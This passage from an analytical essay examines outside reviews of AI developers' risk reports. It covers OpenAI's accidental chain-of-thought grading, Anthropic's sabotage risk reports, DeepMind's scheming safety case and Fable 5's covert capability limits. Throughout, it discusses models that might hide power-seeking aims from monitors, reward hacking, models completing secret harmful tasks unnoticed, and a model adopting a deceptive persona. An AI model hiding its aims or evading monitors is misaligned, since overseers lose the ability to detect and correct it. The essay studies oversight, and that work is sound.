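OpenAI also tracked how well a monitor could read the models' reasoning, using a score from its earlier research. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes that research, which uses three kinds of tests. Intervention tests change something about a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer. In outcome-property tests, it has to tell whether the result has a certain property, such as having been obtained by cheating.

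The score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work would score 0.72. One that flags everything as cheating would catch every case but score zero, because it would clear no honest work.

This score stayed fairly constant over the training stages that included exposed graders. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the exposure. The rest of the training might have made the reasoning easier to monitor while the exposed graders made it harder, leaving the score flat.

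Rerunning the training can separate the two effects. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the mistake corrected, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the only evidence for that model is that its score held steady.

An average can also hide a decline on one kind of task. Guan and colleagues followed two earlier training runs and found no material loss of monitorability overall. But on some tasks that the model could solve with little reasoning, its chains of thought grew shorter and monitorability fell.

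Redwood has no major objection to how the score works, but it objects that the model could have stopped writing something important that the tests don't cover. Together, the comparison of graders and the stable score make it unlikely that the exposure had a huge, easily measured effect, which Redwood had considered plausible beforehand. Redwood calls this moderately strong evidence that the training did no serious damage.

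### A harm that both measurements would miss

Redwood describes a hypothetical case that fits all of OpenAI's evidence but would still be worrying. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories where the grader can see the chain of thought, the model mentions there that it wants power for purposes its developers never intended. The grader gives those trajectories a lower score and ignores the reasoning in all the others. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning these aims but still has them, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

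OpenAI's comparison of graders would not detect this, because a difference in 0.1% of scores could not be distinguished from the disagreements caused by wording. The monitorability score would not detect it either, because the model would reason about hints and coding tasks as openly as before.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all trajectories with such a penalty would be 1.5% times 0.1%, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives the product as 1.5e-4, or 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. In a hypothetical training run of ten million trajectories, exposed graders would score 150,000, and 150 of those would receive the penalty.

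The printed figure would be correct if the chain of thought changed 1% of the exposed graders' scores, the largest effect that Redwood thinks the comparison might have missed. A footnote in the review correctly applies that figure to a guessed total of ten trillion tokens for GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning, so the chain of thought could have affected the scores on up to 1.5 billion of them. In the power-seeking case, the corresponding number would be 150 million.

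The 1.5% figure is slightly uncertain because OpenAI referred to a "portion of training which had CoT grading", and the reviewers could not tell how large that portion was. They cautiously assumed that the 1.5% applies to all of the model's reinforcement learning. If it applies only to one portion, the true share is smaller.

The hypothetical penalty is rare but always applies to the same kind of statement, so it could change how often the model makes such statements while hardly affecting the average reward. Redwood contrasts this with a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but lets it change the score by one point out of ten 1% of the time. This influence would be harder to spot in the grader's scores. But if it had been strong enough to make the reasoning dangerously hard to monitor, Redwood expects the monitorability score would probably have changed.

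OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the power-seeking case unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have good reasons, since, as Redwood acknowledges, people at the company or models that search for anomalies may have read enough trajectories to notice such statements. If 0.1% of trajectories contained one, reading 3,000 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The trajectories would have to come from early in training, though, because the model would have stopped making the statements by the end. OpenAI could perhaps have strengthened its case by saying how many early trajectories it had checked and what the readers were looking for. Redwood adds that readers might still overlook statements that were only close to power-seeking.

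### How much training would it take?

Whether 150 penalties, or 150,000, would be enough to change what a model writes is an empirical question, but Redwood offers a rough way to think about it. If the chain of thought accounts for very little of the variation in reward, a long training run should change the reasoning about as much as a much shorter run in which the chain of thought accounts for all of it. For example, suppose the chain of thought's effect on reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward. Training on a billion trajectories would then change the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 in which only the chain of thought affected the reward.

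This proportional rule holds for the simplest form of reinforcement learning with very small updates. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it in practice, but said the teams who train the largest models probably know much more.

Applying the rule requires knowing how much training there was, but OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls this scale the most important fact missing from the report. It thinks the total may be so large that even 1.5 in 10,000 of it would exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. That research also used less capable models. With the corrected share for the power-seeking case, the amount would be ten times smaller, so the comparison would be less worrying.

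OpenAI answered part of this concern with controlled experiments. Its researchers put pressure on chains of thought during training and checked whether properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded changed. They did not change at the amounts of training tested. All but one of the experiments put more samples under this pressure than the training of any of the released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. This comparison usefully indicates the scale of the accident without revealing the number of affected samples, which is the figure that matters most.

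Redwood finds these results compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested, but doubts that they carry over to everything else a model might write, since some habits may respond to training much faster than others. An April 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* gives this doubt some support. The researchers trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which the chain of thought followed instructions about how to reason. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average ability to follow such instructions in their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The study tested instruction-following rather than concealment of an aim, and it used a different training method, but it shows that one property of the chain of thought can change after very little training.

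Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments on properties closer to the ones it worries about. For instance, researchers could start with a model that mentions a harmless but unusual aim in one out of 1,000 trajectories, penalise only those mentions, and count how many penalties it takes to stop them. They could then ask the model directly about the aim to see whether it was gone or just no longer appeared in the reasoning.

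### What would be lost

Even in the power-seeking case, Redwood thinks a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something damaging. The model would have learned not to mention its aims in general, but it would still have to think through a harmful action, and that reasoning would probably remain visible. The developer would mainly lose knowledge of the model's aims. It might unknowingly release a model with a bad aim that it could have investigated, and perhaps corrected, if the model had mentioned it during training.

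The reviewer tentatively puts the chance that the exposure suppressed statements of this kind at about 3%. If it did, evidence would be lost, the model might also misbehave in subtle ways, and later models trained partly on its output might inherit the problem. OpenAI's report does not emphasise these possibilities, and its measurements do little to exclude them.

A monitor's ability to catch harmful actions also depends on the system around it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that work in October 2026, five months after OpenAI's report. The findings are a reason not to treat monitoring as a complete substitute for knowing a model's aims, though they don't show that the accidental grading did any harm.

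Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a new model could inherit unreliable reasoning even if no grader saw its own chain of thought. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning, since a model rewarded for answers that sound careful and agreeable may start to reason in the same style. Redwood considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of exposure OpenAI found. A commenter on the review added that training a model to copy even honest chains of thought could teach it that its reasoning should look nice, but wasn't sure how much this matters in practice.

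The monitorability score could reflect damage from any of these causes, but OpenAI's argument is about changes during the affected stages. If a model's reasoning was already unreliable when those stages began, a stable score would mean only that the reasoning had not become less reliable.

### What OpenAI added and what it kept back

OpenAI gave Redwood the draft about a week before publication and discussed it with the reviewer in detail. At first he struggled to judge the main claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then revised the report to answer all of his most important questions and address his most important criticisms. The review doesn't list the questions or the changes, so the public can't compare the two versions or see which claims the first one left unsupported.

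Some information was still missing or unclear when the review appeared:

- OpenAI did not disclose the scale of its reinforcement learning.
- It gave no reasons for thinking the power-seeking case unlikely.
- In various places it said that something was fine on the basis of evidence it didn't share.
- It did not give the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, relative to the normal variation in reward.
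- It left unclear how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training the 1.5% referred to.

Only the first of these has a stated commercial reason. The fourth is a ratio, so publishing it would not have revealed the amount of training or the content of any trajectory. It would also have come closest to giving readers an upper bound on the effect.

### Three ways to treat missing information

How convincing the report is depends heavily on how a reader treats these gaps, and Redwood describes three approaches. One is to assume that the missing facts would support OpenAI's conclusion and that staff have good reasons when they call a scenario unlikely. On that basis, the reviewer finds the report very reasonable.

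One can also ignore undefended evidence and judge only what OpenAI has shown. The staff's assurance then counts neither for nor against the company, and the report looks somewhat weaker because several of its steps depend on such assurances. The reviewer says this approach is closest to his own.

The harshest test is whether the evidence would convince someone who thought OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade. Redwood says the evidence is "absolutely not convincing" by that standard. A company determined to reassure people could have tried several measures of monitorability and published only the ones that stayed flat. Readers can't rule this out from the report, even if OpenAI didn't do it.

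The right approach depends on what the reader has to decide. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-5.4 Thinking is probably all right can reasonably give OpenAI some credit for looking for the mistake itself and disclosing it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a much more dangerous system has a stronger reason to assume the worst, because an error would do more harm and the developer would have more to gain from a favourable answer. But if the regulator assumes the worst, a developer with legitimate secrets could never make its case in public, and would need to show the evidence to someone independent who could vouch for it.

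The reviewer concludes overall that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the news of the mistake would otherwise have added. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2%. The 80% is not his confidence that the models were safe. His conclusion covers only the risk of deploying the affected models, and he reached it by personal judgment rather than calculation. He also says that Redwood hopes to do more reviews of this kind and invites AI companies to get in touch, which gives him some reason to stay on good terms with developers, although he did publish the criticisms that OpenAI's changes had not resolved.

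Redwood is more critical of the mistake itself. It accepts that OpenAI's detection system may reliably prevent this particular error in future, but argues that companies must learn to catch such errors before several leading models are affected, especially as companies hand more development work to AI systems that may not notice the errors.

### Other outside reviewers

METR lists no review of OpenAI's report among its published updates or research notes, although both lists run into November 2026. Neither list therefore contains a request that OpenAI move a limitation, state how far its samples overlapped, give a bound or drop a claim. Redwood's reviewer asked for the missing ratio, which is close to a bound, and for further experiments. The review doesn't mention asking OpenAI to withdraw anything, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

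The changes were easier to follow in METR's earlier review of OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations along with details of how OpenAI had responded.

Apollo Research has since taken on a related task with much better access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. They are to have access to selected versions of models saved during training, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, none of which Redwood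 had when it reviewed the accidental grading.

The terms also cover assurances like the one OpenAI's staff gave Redwood. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can check. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

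## Anthropic's sabotage risk report and METR's review of it

Redwood's reviewer persuaded OpenAI to change its draft but didn't list the changes. One change to a risk report that Anthropic published in October 2025 is easier to trace. Anthropic had told METR, its outside reviewer, that training had put negligible pressure on its model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the claim might be wrong, and revised the report before releasing it.

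### The headline claim and its support

Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes harm that people deliberately use a model to cause. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) rated this risk for Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic gave no probability because it didn't think people understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. The rating also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

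*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might have later. Little depended on its conclusion, because Opus 4 was still below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's safety policy would have relied on such a report. The work still took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of Bowman's 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

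Anthropic based its conclusion on three general claims about Opus 4. Claim 1 was that the model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. As evidence, Anthropic cited the model's test results, its frequent obvious mistakes and its similarity to earlier models.

Claim 2 is that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. Much of the evidence came from tests in which the model had to do something harmful without alerting a monitor. In one test, the model had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and it mentioned the secret task whenever it wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic said it wasn't highly confident that it had elicited the model's best performance on these tests.

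Claim 3 was that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions, although it might act badly in rare, isolated situations. To support this claim, Anthropic relied on an audit that used more than a dozen methods and on its monitoring of the model in use.

Anthropic then assessed nine routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. It was least able to rule out a model deliberately leaking the company's secrets, but it also considered this route the furthest removed from catastrophic harm.

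The three claims depend on one another. The case for Claim 3 relies on Claim 2, because a clean audit would be weaker evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals if the model could hide its reasoning. Claim 2 relies partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought.

### What METR could see and ask

METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team the draft with its proposed redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received the unredacted text, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from the model's alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The two organisations shared a Slack channel, and Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

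METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that training had not directly penalised reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. The public can read the checklist but not the answers, including which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

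METR got permission to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If one in five employees with relevant knowledge would have contradicted a false answer, interviewing one of them at random would have had a 20% chance of exposing it, and interviewing ten would have had an 89% chance.

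METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and confirmed that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the removed text fit the company's two stated reasons for redacting, which were to prevent misuse and to protect commercial secrets. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were details of how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR could not verify the estimate directly.

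A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. METR reported that Anthropic did not modify the text and that the process did not change METR's conclusions or tone.

### How "negligible" changed

Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked how much, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised several sections of the report.

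In the published version, Anthropic wrote that training "did apply some optimization pressure" that had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributed the earlier answer to internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure but had moved away from it when training Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It credited its work with METR for speeding up some of these changes.

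The revision weakened part of the support for Claim 2, because all three of the claim's concealment tests involved monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that deliberate deception had distorted the results, and kept both the claim and the "very low" rating. It gave METR further details of the pressure but did not publish how much there was, so outsiders can't judge how much the revision should have mattered. The admission appears in the discussion of Claim 2 but not in the report's summary.

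The mistake appears to be honest, and most of the checks METR used can miss an honest mistake. An employee might repeat the same misunderstanding in an interview, and the unredacted report would not reveal it if the people who wrote the report shared it. METR caught this one because it asked for a quantity, and Anthropic had to investigate its own training to answer.

### The issues that remained

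METR graded its disagreements by how much they affected the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue added real uncertainty to one of the supporting claims without affecting the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would affect the conclusion. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version contains nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

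These counts don't show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed. METR cautions that some of the remaining issues were new, and that Anthropic also addressed points raised only in conversation or in other messages. If two of the nine minor issues were new, for example, then ten of the original 17 were dropped from the list, not eight. METR didn't publish the dropped issues, so readers can't compare the two versions item by item.

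METR agreed with Claim 1 and mostly agreed with Claims 2 and 3, but thought Anthropic overstated some of the evidence. Two of the three significant issues concerned what the model's written reasoning might leave out. On Claim 2, METR thought Opus 4 might show few signs of a misaligned goal because it didn't need to write about it, especially after the training pressure that Anthropic had disclosed. On Claim 3, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably fake good behaviour across so many tests without its written reasoning revealing it. METR replied that recognising a test may be simple enough to need no written reasoning, in which case Claim 2, which is about complex tasks, gives little reassurance. It concluded that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out this problem in its alignment assessment.

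METR also found that Anthropic had overstated its evidence on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic had penalised the hacks it caught, and it reported that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in the model's code. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model wasn't learning to conceal its hacks. METR objected that it isn't obvious what the two rates would look like if the model were learning to conceal them.

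METR made a similar complaint about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that auditors can practise on them. Anthropic's auditing methods had caught the planted behaviour in both of its exercises. METR wasn't surprised, since the behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought the results were little evidence of whether the methods would catch rarer or subtler ones.

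The third significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought current models might be able to carry out such actions if a company took no precautions, so the assessment could depend heavily on Anthropic's precautions. METR also wanted future reports to identify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion, which is close to what STREAM requires.

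METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. These reasons weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of the assessments it had used.

In its next report, in early 2026, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was also "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that reviewers don't have before a model's release.

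### Exposed reasoning in later models

METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on March 12, 2026. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which is mainly about Claude Mythos Preview. It disclosed that a technical error in training had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which are trained to score outputs. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

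The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep information out of its chain of thought.

One test result is consistent with such an effect. On a version of the secret-task test, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with a long chain of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change. The exposure might have contributed, but so might Mythos Preview's much greater capability. OpenAI separated such causes for one of its models by rerunning the training, but Anthropic's update mentions no similar experiment.

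According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had already disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that a similar, earlier fault exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. A press report on Webull says that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put exposure for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 2.7% of episodes or more, and that new controls aim to bring it below 0.1%. Because 2.7% is a lower bound, it doesn't show that exposure fell below 8%.

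Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first technical error. It calls the 8% error directly harmful because the error significantly reduces confidence that the model's chain of thought would reveal an intent to misbehave. It accepts that the consequences are limited for now because the models aren't very dangerous and the company's risk reports don't depend much on readable reasoning. It is more concerned that a company that can't reliably carry out its training plan can't fully trust its safety assessments either, and that AI systems that might miss such errors will take over more of this work. Redwood also thanks Anthropic for the openness that made this outside criticism possible.

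A Redwood researcher doubts that the accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that ordinary training on the final output matters more, since Claude sometimes reasons there. If he is right, eliminating the accidents would leave most of the pressure on Claude's reasoning in place.

### Would 100 samples have been enough?

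Redwood suggests that Anthropic could probably have caught the 8% error by having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent samples include at least one affected episode is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The results for the shares above are:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of catching it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
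|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

Redwood's suggestion is therefore sound for the larger error, even if the reader is careless. Someone who recognised only half of the affected examples would still have about a 98% chance of noticing at least one. But the reader must know to look for exposed reasoning, and the miscommunication over Opus 4 suggests that some readers may not.

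The samples must also span all of training. The error affected particular groups of tasks, so reading many episodes of the same task would add little. If an auditor picked ten training environments at random and read ten episodes from each, the chance of finding a fault present in 8% of environments would be only about 57%.

Redwood acknowledges that a random audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, and suggests concentrating some auditing on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If a fault affecting 0.01% of all samples fell entirely within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the samples there, and reading 300 of those samples would give about a 95% chance of catching it. Redwood also proposes an automated check in which the developer alters only the chain of thought in many episodes and sees whether the reward changes.

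Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it should have taken a couple of person-weeks. It describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. The sampling calculation doesn't depend on that account, and it supports the view that the 8% error was easy to find.

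### A review with little help from the developer

Reviewers can also work from what a developer has already published. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming because a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and Gemini lacked at least one of them.

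Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also could not tell what "severe harm" meant, or whether "internal deployment" covered one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They spent part of their time supplying their own definitions and risk analyses.

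They still found substantial weaknesses. Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues countered with two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and a bad software release in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to challenge the assumption.

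Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the tested abilities, and only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They judged the document by the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, which is demanding if Google DeepMind meant it as research. They said the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised the company for publishing its argument.

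This sort of review can expose a missing definition or a weak inference. It would have been unlikely to catch Anthropic's mistake about training pressure, because an outsider would have needed the training records to show that "negligible" was wrong. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. When evidence must stay confidential, they recommend that developers say it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

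### Claude's criticisms of Anthropic's 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much broader risk report with a review written by one of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything, a review that took 24 minutes.

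Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that the report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment, when the company could have published a less specific account.

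Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report with the criticisms included, so readers learned that part of the report was too reassuring but did not get a corrected version. In 2025, by contrast, METR's questions had led Anthropic to change the text itself.

Leaked data had already come up in the 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts from research on such deception. METR asked for more detail about that episode. The August report has a section on repeated training on such transcripts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

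Claude had broad access to internal material, but it isn't an independent reviewer. Anthropic trained it, and it was assessing the company's claims about Claude models, a conflict it acknowledged at the start of its review. Its willingness to criticise the draft gives the review some credibility, but readers still can't tell what it overlooked. A model with a serious hidden flaw would also be a poor reviewer of the evidence about that flaw.

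Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk in this report. It later explained that it considered the risk "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff had disagreed about the change.

Anthropic also disclosed that, for eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

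An automated search of the exchanges flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous output. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only 30 of the 378, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence.

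### Review by invitation

METR's review of the pilot is strong evidence that questions from outside reviewers can lead to corrections in a report before publication. The review led Anthropic to change a factual claim and, by its own account, some of its training practices. Similar errors still occurred later. A review of one report could hardly have prevented them, since that would have required someone to keep checking the training itself.

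The review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation at every stage. The company chose to commission it, supplied the evidence, decided whether its checklist answers could be public and had the right to inspect METR's text. None of this seems to have softened METR's conclusions, and METR later reported publicly that one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. But the pilot was an easy case, because the stakes were low and both sides agreed about the result. A developer that expected a damaging review of a valuable model would have more reason to limit the reviewer's access or not to commission a review.

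Reviewers don't need an invitation to review published documents, but the developer still has to publish something worth reviewing. Barrett and colleagues worried that their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future, so they tried to keep it constructive.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company itself deems the report "significantly redacted". In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that receives the reports, the power to request an external review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust did not use that power for the August report. Mowshowitz, who was impressed by how much Anthropic had disclosed, thinks the trust should use it next time.

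## Where a limitation appears: the Claude Fable 5 system card and METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can get a developer to correct a report, but the correction helps only readers who see it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it described an unusual limitation of the model in a 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement, where most customers and journalists would look first.

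### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also supplies to a few vetted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It described classifiers (separate AI systems that detect risky requests) for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any flagged request, and Anthropic said users would "be informed whenever this occurs".

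The system card originally described a fourth safeguard, in a passage that Willison (2026) copied before Anthropic replaced it. Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as requests to design training infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. It would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity with added signals, or making small trained adjustments to the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

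Anthropic gave two reasons in the same passage. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) called the paragraph "buried", and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* located it on page 13. "Buried" is slightly unfair, because page 13 of the revised card is the second page of the main text, which follows the executive summary and seven pages of contents. But the sentence introducing Fable's safeguards in the executive summary names only biology and cybersecurity as examples, and the change log records no edit to it. Someone could have read the announcement and the summary in full without learning about the hidden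 safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published on launch day, repeated the announcement's list of subjects when explaining the safeguards.

The omission also made another sentence in the announcement misleading. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that in those sessions Fable's performance was "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. That claim also covered sessions with secretly weakened answers, since those would have involved no switch either. Such sessions were too rare to affect the overall figure much, but a researcher in one of them would have had Anthropic's false assurance that Fable was performing about as well as Mythos 5.

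### The reaction and the reversal

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on the day of the release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, complained that the damaging part of the safety story fell "under the fold". He called a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told "categorically misaligned". Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought this "secret sabotage" would help those who say that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else's. Other critics, according to Understanding AI, worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

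This anger was mostly about the policy and its secrecy, and much less about the passage's page number. Putting the passage in the first line of the announcement would not have satisfied Howard or told a researcher whether Fable had weakened a particular answer.

Late on June 10, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and that developers whose software calls the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The statement did not mention the omission from the announcement. The announcement still lists three classifiers, although Anthropic has edited it to credit a partner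 in a biology test.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and explained the revision in a change log. The introduction now lists frontier AI development with the other restricted subjects. According to a section on page 250, the initial safeguard "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic does not mention there or in the change log that it had meant to hide the safeguard from users, so readers have to find a copy of the old text to learn what the outcry was about.

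### Whether publication was enough

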